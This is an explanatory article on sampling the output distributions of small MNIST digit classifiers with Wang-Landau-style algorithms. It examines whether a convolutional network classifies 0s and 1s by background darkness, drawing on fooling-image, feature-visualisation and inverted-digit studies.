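Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the combined sampler converges to the right answer, although each of its two parts has one. *Understanding and Improving the Wang-Landau Algorithm* proves convergence for the original Wang–Landau algorithm, assuming that the program waits long enough between updates for successive positions to be independent. The theory behind Gibbs-with-Gradients assumes that f is fixed, but here f changes at every step because S̃ does.

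*Wang-Landau algorithm as stochastic optimization and its acceleration* (Dai and Liu, 2020) comes close to filling the gap with a more general proof. It shows that the Wang–Landau algorithm is a form of stochastic gradient descent, a family of methods also used to train neural networks. The proof allows any kind of proposal, provided that the influence of the walk's starting point fades at a steady rate and the increment shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The average squared error then shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. The constant could be enormous for a walk through 256⁷⁸⁴ images, so even this result would not show that a run of practical length is long enough.

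The gradient-based sampler also reduces its increment differently, halving it whenever H is flat. Belardinelli and Pereyra, in *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states*, tested this schedule on an 8-by-8 Ising model, for which they knew the exact counts. The error fell with the first halvings but then levelled off, whichever flatness threshold they used. Repeated halving shrinks the increment so quickly that the remaining steps cannot add up to a large correction.

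They recommend halving the increment only until it reaches 1/t and setting it to 1/t from then on, where t is the number of steps divided by the number of bins. The error then keeps falling in proportion to 1/√t. This change would be easy to make to the gradient-based sampler and would reduce the program's dependence on the flatness check, which *Optimal Modification Factor and Convergence of the Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2008) describes as a poor indicator of convergence.

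Sampling is also difficult for larger networks. Liu and colleagues tried their sampler on ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that labelled all the test images of 0s and 1s correctly. In the first iteration, the sampler covered logits from about −220 to −33 and then reached a sharp drop in S. They restarted it in the range from −30 to 20, which contains the logits of real digits, but it was still converging when they reported their results, so they drew no conclusions about this network's output distribution.

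### Later samplers

The gradient-based sampler changes one pixel at a time, so it needs hundreds of accepted steps to replace a whole background. *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) switched to the discrete Langevin proposal, which also uses the gradient but can change many pixels in one step. The paper uses the output distribution to estimate precision and recall over the input space.

They also changed the proposals. In the earlier sampler, the slope of S̃ determines how strongly a proposal pushes the logit up or down. The new sampler replaces the slope with a number β, which is the same for the forward and reverse proposals. One version draws β at random from a range of positive and negative values. Another pushes the logit up until it reaches the highest value found so far, then pushes it back down. If the current bin has had too few visits, it sets β to 0.1, which changes the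 image only slightly and lets the walk stay in the bin longer.

Sweeping should reduce the time the walk spends going back and forth over the same logits. But the sweep's direction depends on where the walk has already been, which takes the method further from the conditions of the standard proofs. *OMNIINPUT* describes these changes as heuristic. The paper leaves out the ordinary ResNet trained on 0s and 1s because of the earlier sampling problems.

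A 2024 revision of the paper uses parallel tempering, which *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an efficient way to sample distributions with several separate peaks. It runs several walks at once, each at a different "temperature". For a network, one walk might visit each image in proportion to exp(βy(x)), so a positive β favours high logits and a negative β favours low ones. From time to time, the program proposes that two walks swap images. If walk 1 is at x₁ and walk 2 is at x₂, it accepts the swap with probability

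min(1, exp((β₁ − β₂)(y(x₂) − y(x₁))))

The swaps let an image that arose in one walk continue in another, so a walk is less likely to get stuck.

Each walk distorts the output distribution in a known way, so the program can undo the distortion. This is called histogram reweighting. In the four-pixel example, suppose each lit pixel doubles an image's weight, which corresponds to β = 0.69. The walk then visits the five outputs in the ratio 1 : 8 : 24 : 32 : 16. Dividing by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gives back the original counts of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With larger images, each walk covers only part of the logit range, so the program must combine results from walks whose ranges overlap. The researchers checked this approach on a space of 10⁸ inputs, small enough to count in full.

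In parallel tempering, each walk's target stays fixed, so the standard convergence theory applies. But these walks rarely visit logits that are much rarer than those on both sides. Wang and Landau designed their algorithm partly to cross such gaps.

*OMNIINPUT* also compared images from different samplers, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. An ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler and the researchers' own sampler produced essentially the same patterns at the same logits. Such patterns are therefore less likely to be a by-product of one algorithm, although the comparison was by eye and didn't involve the MNIST network with the dark backgrounds.

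## What did the sampled images show?

*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* ran its sampler on two networks that tell 0s from 1s. The abstract reports that both networks gave very negative logits to most unrecognisable images. The paper first appeared as a preprint, and ICML, a large machine-learning conference, published it in July 2023 with the same abstract. The abstract doesn't mention dark backgrounds, but the preprint's introduction and results do.

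### The two networks

The first network was a small convolutional network that represents each pixel as a list of 256 entries, as the sampler does. It then applies three layers of 3-by-3 filters (3, 32 and 128 filters), average pooling, and a weighted sum that gives the logit. The list format gives the network separate weights for every grey value, so it can treat a nearly black pixel differently from a black one. Pure black is by far the most common pixel value in its MNIST training images.

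If the filters move one pixel at a time, each response in the last layer depends on a patch of only 7 by 7 pixels. Average pooling then discards the patch's position. The network can detect edges, stroke ends and pieces of curve, but it cannot directly check whether there is a hole in the middle of the frame.

The network labelled 97.8 per cent of the 2,115 test images correctly, making about 46 errors. That is poor for such an easy pair of digits, since the best single-pixel rule gets about 99 per cent. Estimates of the accuracy of a rule based on total brightness range from 84 to 97 per cent, so this network's score is more consistent with a brightness shortcut than a near-perfect score would be.

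The second network, ResNet-18, labelled every test image correctly. The evidence about backgrounds comes mostly from the first network, the weaker of the two.

### Static counts as a 0

The researchers had expected most images to get a logit near 0, which means the network gives the two digits about equal probability. They also expected a small peak on each side for images that resemble real digits.

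For the small network, by contrast, the count was highest at the negative edge of the logit range, around −55, and fell steadily as the logit rose. A logit of −55 means the network gives the image about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of being a 1. The real test digits have logits between −20 and 12, so the network gave static a higher probability of being a 0 than it gave any handwritten 0 in the test set.

To explain this, the researchers suggested that static is closer to a 0 than to a 1. They measured the average distance from random noise to the images of each digit and got 0.3121 for 0s and 0.3236 for 1s, a difference of less than 4 per cent.

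These figures fit a mean squared difference between pixels, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. On average, a random pixel differs by 1/3 from a black or white pixel, but by only 1/12 from a mid-grey one, so the digit with more grey pixels is closer to static. Grey pixels lie mostly along the edges of strokes, and a 0 has a longer outline than a 1. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the amount of ink or the darkness of the background.

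Total brightness would be a simpler explanation. A random image has a mean pixel value of about 127, compared with 44 for an average 0 and 19 for an average 1. A network that classified bright images as 0 and dim ones as 1 would confidently classify a random image as 0, although other rules could give the same result.

### What the images looked like

Each saved image comes 50,000 pixel changes after the previous one, an average of about 64 changes per pixel, which should make the two images unrelated. The researchers displayed ten images chosen at random from the 200 in each five-logit group, starting at a logit of −30.

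They looked through the first five columns of this display and the last one, and found no recognisable digits. The column width is unclear because the caption gives the first column as −30 to −27.5, which is half the width stated in the text. The first five columns would reach −5 and cover much of the range where real 0s lie if each is five units wide, but would stop at −17.5 and barely enter that range if each is 2.5 units wide.

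The preprint also reports that none of the hundreds of sampled images was recognisable. If the 200 images in a group were sampled independently and none is a digit, digits probably make up less than about 1.5 per cent of the population they were drawn from. The true share could be far lower, since a sample of 200 would probably contain no digits whether the share were one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

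As the logit for 1 rose, more of the images had a black background. The sampled images reached a logit of 18, and some unrecognisable ones had a higher logit for 1 than any handwritten 1 in the test set.

The researchers judged the darkening by eye. They didn't report each group's average pixel value or number of black pixels, so it's hard to say how closely darkness follows the logit. Gradual darkening across the whole range would suggest something different from a sudden change around 0, where the network's answer switches.

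Among the 5-by-5 images that the researchers used to check their method, those with logits from 0 to 20 had white pixels at the centre, while those with logits from −20 to −30 had black pixels there. The researchers thought the network used on these images had probably learned to detect ink in the middle of a 1 and a gap in the middle of a 0. If so, a dark centre was evidence for a 0, whereas in the larger images a dark background went with a 1.

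### An impossible ratio

The preprint's rarity factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰ for images at a logit of 18 can't be a true ratio of counts, because it exceeds the number of possible input images. The preprint also reports that images at a logit of −20 are e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than those around −55.

These factors are easier to understand as numbers of fixed pixels. Fixing one pixel at a particular value divides the number of possible images by 256, or about e^5.55. Fixing about 361 of the 784 pixels, for instance by making them all black, therefore divides it by e²⁰⁰⁰. A factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰ would require fixing 992 pixels, more than the image has.

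The researchers describe their result as a "rough but quantitative" picture of the network's performance, but the figure at 18 can't be used quantitatively. The figure at −20 is possible, though it comes from the same run and may also be too high. For the same reason, the steepness of the output distribution is unreliable, even if its general direction is right.

The error doesn't affect the logits of the sampled images, because the program computes these by running the network on each image. It also doesn't directly favour dark images over light ones with the same logit, because the sampler's target weight for an image depends only on its logit, even when the estimated count is badly wrong.

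However, if the run was too short, the walk may have missed images with the same high logits but lighter backgrounds.

### The larger network

ResNet-18's logits went down to about −220, where the network gives an image less than a 1 in 10⁹⁵ chance of being a 1. Between −220 and the sharp drop in the count near −33, the images were unrecognisable and the researchers saw no obvious pattern in them. In particular, they did not see the gradual darkening they had seen with the small network.

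Images from the separate run between −30 and 20 had pixel patterns much like the small network's, but with broader noisy borders. The preprint's introduction describes a clear pattern of background darkness in both networks.

The evidence for ResNet-18 is weaker because the sampler was still converging. It started from a real test digit with a black background, and some of that darkness could remain in the samples if the sampler hasn't moved far enough from that image. The abstract's claim that ResNet-18 gave very negative logits to most unrecognisable images has a similar problem, since the researchers say elsewhere that they avoid conclusions about this network's output distribution.

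### How firmly did they conclude that the network uses the background?

In the introduction, the researchers "speculate" that both networks use background darkness as a "backdoor" to the label. In the results, they write that the small network "may heavily rely on the background to classify the images". They call for more rigorous experiments before drawing a definite conclusion. They also note that their findings apply to the particular networks they trained, and that a different design, dataset or set of random starting weights could change the results.

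They are less cautious about what the network understands. At the end of the same paragraph, they say without hedging that it "does not truly understand the semantic structure of the digits". They base this claim on the missing digits and the black backgrounds, so it depends on the same images as the suggestion they hedge with "may".

### Earlier images that fooled digit classifiers

Researchers already knew that networks could be very confident about meaningless images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images with an evolutionary algorithm. They used a version of LeNet trained on all ten MNIST digits, with an error rate of 0.94 per cent.

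Their program kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each digit. It repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any digit, it replaced that image.

In one version of the experiment, the program started from random static and changed individual pixels. Within 50 generations, it had produced images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. In a two-class network, that confidence would correspond to a logit of about 9. The images still looked like static to people, including those classified as 1s, so LeNet could classify an image as a 1 with high confidence without a clean black background. However, LeNet isn't directly comparable with the small network, because it has fully connected layers and chooses among ten digits.

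In another version, the program generated images from mathematical functions of each pixel's position, which tends to produce lines and repeated shapes. These images were also unrecognisable, but those labelled 1 often had vertical bars and those labelled 2 often had a horizontal bar in the lower half, as those digits do. Nguyen and colleagues saw similar features in 50 other runs and concluded that the program was exploiting features that LeNet had learned from real digits.

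A second network with the same design but different starting weights also classified the sampled images. On average, it agreed with the first on the label for 46 per cent of the images, and both were at least 99 per cent confident in the same label for 27 per cent. The images therefore depended partly on features that both networks had learned and partly on quirks of one network.

Training the network on fooling images did not stop new ones from fooling it. The researchers added 6,000 fooling images to the training set as an eleventh class and retrained the network, then repeated this with 1,000 new images each time. By the fifteenth network, the extra class made up a quarter of the training images, but the evolutionary algorithm still found unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

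Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns only where to draw the boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "1" can be vastly larger than the part that contains handwritten 1s. An image can lie in this region, far from any boundary, and get a confident label even though it looks nothing like a digit.

This search was designed to maximize confidence, so it could not show how common such images are. The Wang–Landau sampler can in principle estimate this, but its counts for the small network are unreliable.

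### A second round of sampling

Later in 2023, Liu and colleagues again trained networks on MNIST 0s and 1s for *OMNIINPUT*. They used the sampler that can change many pixels in one step, and this time people scored each sampled image from 0 to 1 for how much it looked like a 1.

The average score at logit z is r(z). To estimate the precision of the network's "1" labels above a threshold λ, they weighted the scores by the output distribution:

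precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

Both sums run over logits of at least λ. Because ρ can differ enormously between logits, the logits in that range with the largest ρ usually determine the result.

| Network | Test accuracy | Sampled images with high logits | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 97.87% | Black background, no recognisable digit | 0 at logits 9 to 12 |
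| Fully connected network | 99.95% | A 0 with light and dark swapped | 0.48 to 0.73 at logits 14 to 17 |
| ResNet trained with added noise | 99.95% | A 1 with noise | 0.83 to 0.90 at logits 40 to 43 |

The small network again classified images with black backgrounds as 1s. Its precision was almost zero, and errors in the output distribution would barely change that, because averaging values near zero gives a result near zero whatever the weights. The old sampler changed one pixel at a time. The new one moves differently, so the black backgrounds are less likely to be a by-product of the sampling method.

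It is less clear that a second network behaved like the first, because Liu and colleagues may have sampled the same trained network twice. The designs are very similar, and the earlier accuracy figure of 97.8 per cent could be 97.87 per cent (45 errors on the test set) with the last digit dropped.

The fully connected network gave a high logit to a 0 with light and dark swapped, despite the light background. The swapped image has a dark ring, with a bright patch in the middle where a 1 would have ink. This network has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can respond to brightness where 1s usually have ink and darkness where 0s usually have it. Therefore, not every network trained on these two digits learns a preference for black backgrounds.

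Noise in training doesn't fully explain the better images from the ResNet. A small convolutional network also trained with added noise reached 99.33 per cent test accuracy, but its precision over the input space was still almost zero. *OMNIINPUT* leaves out the ordinary ResNet, so it did not retest the dark backgrounds seen with ResNet-18.

They argued more firmly this time that the small network does not use reliable features such as shape, because a network that did would have produced more sampled images containing shapes. But they did not test whether changing the background of a real digit changed the network's answer, and no later study appears to have done so with these networks.

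## Do those images reveal how the network classifies real digits?

The main evidence that the small network classifies digits by their background is that its sampled images became darker as the logit for "1" rose. But none of those images was a recognisable digit. A network could respond strongly to darkness in static and still classify handwriting by the shape of the strokes.

### Why the samples contain no digits

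At each logit, the sampler mostly returns the most numerous kind of image. *OMNIINPUT* argues that a network using shape would have produced more samples containing shapes, but a rough count that is not in the paper casts doubt on this argument.

An average 1 has about 78 inked pixels on a black background. If each inked pixel could take any of 256 values, each outline would have about 10¹⁸⁸ possible images. There are about 10¹⁰⁹ ways to choose 78 pixels out of 784, and hardly any of them look like a 1, so there are fewer than 10²⁹⁷ clean images of a 1 this size. Images that are black on the left three quarters and static on the right have 196 free pixels, so there are about 10⁴⁷² of them. If the network gave both kinds of image the same logit, the sampler would almost never return a 1. The lack of digits among the samples is therefore not evidence that the network ignores shape in clean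 handwriting.

Liu and colleagues accept that real digits may also produce these logits, but point out that unrecognisable images with the same logits vastly outnumber the digits. They call this a bad model because a high logit alone doesn't show that an image is a digit.

The samples do give some evidence about how the small network classifies noisy handwriting. People could probably still recognise a 1 if its background pixels varied between 0 and 63. There are about 10¹²⁷⁵ ways to fill in the background of a single 1 like this, so if the network gave most of these images high logits, they would dominate the high-logit samples. No such images appeared, so the network probably gives most of them lower logits, if the sampler ran for long enough.

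To handle static properly, a classifier would also have to learn which images are typical, and *OMNIINPUT* points out that ordinary training doesn't require that.

### Evidence from other artificial images

Similar doubts apply to feature visualisation, which searches for a synthetic image that makes one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked whether a network processes such images the same way as photographs. They made synthetic images that maximised the output for a class in Inception-V1, a convolutional photograph classifier. They then compared each layer's responses to these images and to real photographs of that class.

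In the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images resembled photographs of their own class about as much as photographs from two different classes resemble each other. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore ideas but not to confirm them.

The Wang–Landau sampler covers the whole range of logits, not just the maximum, so their result doesn't carry over directly. But researchers could easily run a similar check, because the small network reduces each image to 128 filter means before it calculates the logit. They could compare these means for a sampled image and a real 1 with the same logit. If the means were very different, the network would have calculated the same logit from different features in the two images.

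Synthetic images can still be informative. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants looked at images that strongly activated one part of a network, then chose which of two new images would also activate it. They were right 92 per cent of the time after looking at natural images and did much worse with synthetic ones. But even with a single synthetic image, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

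Results for digit classifiers are mixed too. Hoyt and Owen measured the "mean dimension" of their network's outputs, which is 1 if every pixel contributes separately and at most 784 if the pixels matter only in combination. For images of random greys, their estimate for the probability of a 1 was 4,109, an impossible value that arose because the probability hardly varied on such images. When they drew the pixels from images of a particular digit, the estimates were between 2.9 and 8.4.

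The network's logits, the raw scores that its last step converts into probabilities, were much more stable. Their mean dimension stayed between 1.35 and 1.92 for all ten digits and all 13 ways of drawing the pixels, so noise might be a better guide to logits than to probabilities. But the mean dimension only measures how many pixels act together. Two sets of images could give the same value even if the network relied on different pixels in each.

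### What average pooling implies

The small network's design could produce the darkening whether or not the network classifies digits by their background. Neither paper by Liu and colleagues contains the following derivation. It assumes that the average pooling covers the whole image, which *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* implies but doesn't state.

Let hₖ(p) be the response of filter k in the last layer to the patch at position p. There are P positions, and the network multiplies each filter's mean response by a weight wₖ and adds a constant b. The logit is

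z = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/P) Σₚ hₖ(p) = (1/P) Σₚ s(p), where s(p) = b + Σₖ wₖhₖ(p)

So the logit is the mean of one score per patch, and each score depends on only 7 by 7 pixels. If someone takes an image of static and paints a fraction a of it black, the logit becomes approximately

z(a) ≈ (1 − a) · z_static + a · z_black

The formula is approximate because some patches contain both static and black. For example, if the black area covers the left 21 of the 28 columns, about 27 per cent of the patch positions straddle the boundary.

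Sampling showed that static has a logit of around −55. The preprint doesn't give the logit of a completely black image, so we will assume it is 18, the highest logit the sampler reached.

| Fraction painted black | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate logit | −55 | −37 | −19 | 0 | 11 | 18 |

The classification changes from "0" to "1" when a = 55/73, or about 0.75. It would change at 0.85 if black had a logit of 10, and at 0.65 if black had a logit of 30. In each case, the images get steadily darker as the logit rises.

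The derivation doesn't involve digits, so the same trend should appear in any network of this design that scores black patches higher than static, unless some more varied kind of patch also scores high.

It may also explain the noisy boundaries that the preprint describes in the samples, if those boundaries are the edges of the frame. A pixel near the middle of the frame belongs to 49 patches, while a corner pixel belongs to only one if the filters stay inside the frame. Static therefore lowers the logit least at the edges, so a mostly black image is most likely to keep some there.

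### Two networks with the same trend

Two hypothetical networks show why the trend cannot settle the question. Both give static a score of −55. Network A measures dark area by giving 18 to every black patch and −10 to every patch that contains ink. Network B responds to shape, giving 0 to black patches, positive scores to pieces of vertical stroke, and negative scores to horizontal or curved ones.

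Suppose the 1 is a vertical bar 20 pixels tall and 4 wide, and the 0 is a rectangular ring 20 pixels tall and 16 wide, with a stroke 4 pixels thick. The bar overlaps about 45 per cent of the patch positions, and the ring about 98 per cent.

| | Network A (dark area) | Network B (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| Black patch | 18 | 0 |
| Average patch touching the bar | −10 | 11 |
| Average patch touching the ring | −10 | −9 |
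| Logit of the 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Logit of the 0 | −9 | −9 |

Both networks classify the two digits correctly, with logits within the −20 to 12 range that the preprint reports for real test digits. Painting static black raises the logit in both networks. Network B's very low score on static could be reasonable, because static, like a ring, contains edges in every direction, whereas a vertical bar has mostly vertical edges.

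Network A could produce logits above 0 from black alone, but Network B would need pieces of vertical stroke on a black background. Those pieces could be anywhere in the frame, so the images might still not look like a 1. A description of whatever was left on the black backgrounds would therefore have helped tell the two networks apart, but the preprint mentions only the noisy boundaries.

Average pooling also makes dark area an easy cue for real digits. The ring touches about twice as many patches as the bar, so Network A can separate the two just by distinguishing black patches from inked ones. Pooling discards the patches' positions, but this cue doesn't depend on them. A shape rule would have to rely on small pieces of stroke, without information about how they fit together. Dark area is therefore a plausible shortcut for this design, though the samples don't show that the network uses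 it.

### What the distances from noise measure

Liu and colleagues attributed static's low logits to its distances from 0s (0.3121) and 1s (0.3236). These values are consistent with mean squared differences between pixels. The calculation below, which is also not in the preprint, shows what such distances measure.

Let U be a random pixel, equally likely to take any value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let x be the value of a pixel in a digit. The expected squared difference is

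E[(U − x)²] = 1/3 − x + x² = 1/3 − x(1 − x)

Since x(1 − x) is 0 for both black and white, only grey pixels bring an image closer to noise.

Subtracting the reported distances from 1/3 gives 0.0212 for 0s and 0.0097 for 1s. These differences are the averages of x(1 − x) over the whole image. They correspond to about 67 mid-grey pixels in a 0 and 31 in a 1.

If every pixel were either black or white, both distances to noise would be exactly 1/3, even though the 0s would still have much more ink. Swapping light and dark doesn't change the distances, so a 0 is as close to noise on a white background as on a black one. The distances therefore cannot support an explanation based on background darkness.

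The preprint also gives the distance between 0s and 1s as 0.1652, so noise is almost twice as far from either digit as the digits are from each other. The network is extrapolating far beyond its training images when it classifies noise, and a difference of 0.0115 between the distances from noise to each digit is a weak reason to expect a logit of −55.

### What the accuracy figures add

The small network's accuracy is only slightly above the highest estimate for a rule based on brightness alone. It could have reached that score by relying heavily on darkness and a little on shape, or by using shape poorly.

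ResNet-18 made no errors on the 2,115 test images. Even a brightness rule with 97 per cent accuracy would misclassify about 63 of them, so ResNet-18 must use other information for at least those images. Yet its samples in the range of real digits looked much like the small network's. If those samples are representative, a network's samples can have dark backgrounds even when it needs more than darkness to classify digits.

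*OMNIINPUT* reports a similar comparison using real handwriting, in which Liu and colleagues tested how well each network ranked 1s above Japanese characters from the Kuzushiji-MNIST dataset. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 when every 1 gets a higher logit than every character. The small network and the ResNet trained with added noise both scored 93.93, even though only the ResNet's sampled images had looked like 1s to people at high logits.

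On EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, the small network scored 79.42 and the ResNet scored 95.10. The gap is some evidence that the small network uses a cruder rule. But a handwritten "l" or "I" has little ink and also looks like a 1, so the gap doesn't show whether that rule depends on darkness or shape. Liu and colleagues conclude from the changing rankings that fixed test sets are an unreliable way to compare networks. The scores also suggest that a network's behaviour on static doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on handwriting.

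### Missing controls

The most basic control would be an untrained network. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, found that a network can assign nearly all images to one class before any training. They gave photographs of dogs and cats to untrained networks with two convolutional layers. Some networks replaced negative responses with 0 and used max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each area. These networks usually put nearly all the photographs in one class. Networks with a smoother response function and average pooling most often divided the photographs about evenly between the two classes.

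The small network uses average pooling, but the preprint doesn't specify how the network treats negative responses, so it's unclear how strong its initial bias was. A network can't classify a balanced set of images well unless training removes such a bias. However, training on digits doesn't directly correct the network's answers for static.

It also makes sense to test several networks, because about half of all untrained networks should give a black image a higher logit than static. Random starting weights are normally as likely to be positive as negative, and reversing the signs of the final layer's weights and constant reverses the sign of every logit. With average pooling, images sampled from that half would tend to darken as the logit rose, even though the networks had learned nothing about digits.

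A single trained network with this trend is therefore weak evidence that training caused it. If Liu and colleagues had trained ten networks from different starting weights and all ten had shown the trend, chance would be a poor explanation, since ten coin tosses all land heads only about once in 1,024 tries. They would still need to find out whether the cause was dark area or something like Network B's response to edges.

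Two other controls would have needed no new training. The first is to measure the darkness of the images already saved for each logit group. The pooling formula predicts that the share of black pixels should rise roughly linearly, so a sudden jump near 0 would count against the formula.

The other test is to run the network on a completely black image. A high logit for "1" would mean that the absence of ink is enough to produce a confident "1", as in Network A. A logit near 0 would fit Network B better, and a clearly negative one would make it hard to argue that a dark background alone makes this network answer "1".

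### In defence of the original suggestion

The suggestion about backgrounds in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* is tentative, so the missing controls weaken a strong reading of the paper more than the paper itself. The suggestion is also reasonable, because brightness separates these two digits well and this design can easily use dark area. Similar images turned up for ResNet-18 and, with a later sampler, for the small design again.

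Behaviour on strange images also matters in its own right, because deployed systems receive inputs unlike their training data. Liu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that encounters a pattern, perhaps resembling noise, that an attacker designed to disrupt its recognition of stop signs. A more ordinary example is an empty box on a form, which becomes a black image when converted to the MNIST format. If the network gives a black image a logit of 18 for the digit 1, it would confidently read the empty box as a 1, however well it classified real digits.

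The same applies to methods that use a network's outputs to detect unfamiliar images. They need the network to be less confident about such images, but a logit of −55 for static indicates more confidence. For this purpose, the sampled images are direct evidence of a fault. Still, *OMNIINPUT* gives every possible image equal weight, while a real system would receive far more empty boxes and smudges than pure static.

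### Sampling only images that look like digits

To learn how a network treats handwriting, it would help to sample only images that look handwritten. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, developed a method for this. The user chooses a confidence, such as 100 per cent for "1" or 50 per cent each for "1" and "7", and the program looks for realistic images that produce it. The target distribution is

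p(x | f(x) = p) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = p | x)

Here f(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for image x, p is the chosen list, and p(x) is how common the image is in the data of interest. If p(x) were the same for every possible image, the method would sample static, as the Wang–Landau sampler does. With a p(x) learned from handwriting, it almost never samples static.

Very few images match the chosen confidence exactly, so a random walk would have trouble finding them. The program therefore accepts near misses. When the target is a single class, it multiplies an image's weight by

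exp(−(f(x) − p)² / 2σ²)

where f(x) and p are now single probabilities. Booth and colleagues set σ to 0.05. For a target of 100 per cent, an image with 90 per cent confidence keeps about 14 per cent of its weight, and one with 80 per cent confidence keeps about 0.03 per cent.

The program gets its realistic images from a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image like those in its training set. The walk changes these numbers rather than the pixels directly. For MNIST, Booth and colleagues stopped each run after 2,000 samples, which took about 40 minutes at 1.18 seconds per sample.

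They tried the method on a classifier for all ten digits. Among the 10,000 MNIST test images, they found only 12 for which the classifier gave two digits nearly equal scores, and these covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs. Their program found such images for 38 pairs, but the pair of 0 and 7 was not among them.

Booth and colleagues also found images that classifiers confidently mislabelled. If the generator has never been trained on 1s, any confident label of "1" is probably wrong. Many of the images given that label were thin 8s. They also checked ten images that another classifier, trained on photographs of house numbers and then adapted to MNIST, confidently labelled "1". None was a 1, and the examples they displayed were all 0s. A person can see at once what the classifier got wrong in such images, which is rarely true of static.

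The method can find only failures that its generator can draw. It works only when the list of random numbers is fairly short, and Booth and colleagues used rules of thumb to decide when to stop. The method also doesn't estimate how many images get each logit.

Failures to find an image can also be hard to interpret. The program rarely found ambiguous digits with the sharper of the two types of generator. To check whether the sampler was at fault, the researchers trained a classifier to make uncertain predictions for every digit, and the program then found ambiguous images for all ten pairs they tried. They concluded that the original classifier seldom made uncertain predictions for sharp, realistic digits.

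Realistic images have another drawback for testing whether the network relies on the background. Handwritten 1s have less ink than 0s and a different shape, so a network that uses either cue would be most confident about ordinary-looking 1s. A generator trained only on 0s could be more revealing. Researchers could use it to produce 0s that the small network confidently labels "1" and compare them with equally bright 0s that the network labels correctly. If darkness were the main cue, the mislabeled 0s should be unusually dim, and few equally dim 0s should get the right label. If the network used shape, the mislabeled 0s might instead be so narrow that their two sides run together. Those 0s would also have less ink than usual, so the comparison would need to include dim 0s with a clearly open hole.

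## What happens when the background of real digits is changed?

One direct test of whether a network uses the background is to change the background of a real digit and see whether the classification changes. Several groups have run versions of this test on networks trained on ordinary MNIST. Their networks classified all ten digits, for which total brightness is a weak cue, so the results are only a rough guide to the 0-and-1 networks of Liu and colleagues. Many of the changes also altered the strokes, so it is harder to tell what caused the errors.

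### Inverted digits

The simplest change is to swap light and dark. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, inverting an image replaces each value x with 1 − x, which produces a dark digit on a white background.

In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on ordinary MNIST digits. It correctly labelled 99.21 per cent of ordinary test digits but only 34.65 per cent of those with inverted brightness. They then added shifted and mirror-image copies of the digits to the training set, a common way to make a network more reliable. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary digits, at 99.25 per cent, but fell to 12.38 per cent on inverted ones, little better than guessing. They repeated the experiment several times and got similar results.

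Total brightness alone can't explain the first LeNet-5's answers on inverted digits. These digits have an average pixel value of more than 200 out of 255, compared with 44 for an ordinary 0, the brightest digit. A rule based on total brightness would therefore label every inverted digit "0" and get about 10 per cent right. The first LeNet-5 got more than a third right, and its wrong answers tended to be 4 or 6.

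Hosseini and colleagues argue that people recognise inverted images easily, but they tested this on traffic signs, not digits. Ten people matched pictures of signs to the dataset's classes, with examples of the classes for reference. They got 98.00 per cent of ordinary grey images right and 96.41 per cent of inverted ones. The accuracy of a convolutional network trained on ordinary grey signs fell from 98.12 per cent to 12.29 per cent when the signs were inverted. People would probably do well on inverted digits too, but comparing them with LeNet-5 is uneven because most people have read both dark text on light paper and light text on dark screens, whereas LeNet-5 had been trained only on light digits on black.

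Inversion can also cause errors in a network that uses the digit's outline. A filter that detects the right edge of a light stroke detects the left edge of a dark one, so later layers receive a pattern that never occurred in training.

A low score on inverted digits therefore shows that the network depends on which side of an edge is brighter. Inversion changes every stroke pixel as well as the background, so the low score doesn't show that the network needs a dark background.

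### How training changes the result

Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied how much these scores depend on training. They trained a network with six convolutional layers in three ways and used its accuracy on inverted images to measure shape bias, the tendency to classify objects by shape rather than colour.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on inverted digits |
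|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits only | 99.5% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary and inverted digits, all with correct labels | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary digits with correct labels, inverted digits with the next label up | 99.5% | 0% |

With the shifted labels, an inverted 3 was labeled 4 and an inverted 9 was labeled 0. The network learned this rule almost perfectly, so it used both the digit's shape and the direction of contrast. Testing on ordinary digits could not distinguish the three networks.

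A network can also learn to ignore the direction of contrast without training on any inverted digits. Hosseini and colleagues added ordinary and inverted images of printed letters to the MNIST training set. Accuracy on inverted versions of the MNIST training digits rose from 29.1 to 99.8 per cent. The original failure was therefore due to the narrow range of training images, not because convolutional networks cannot recognise dark digits on white.

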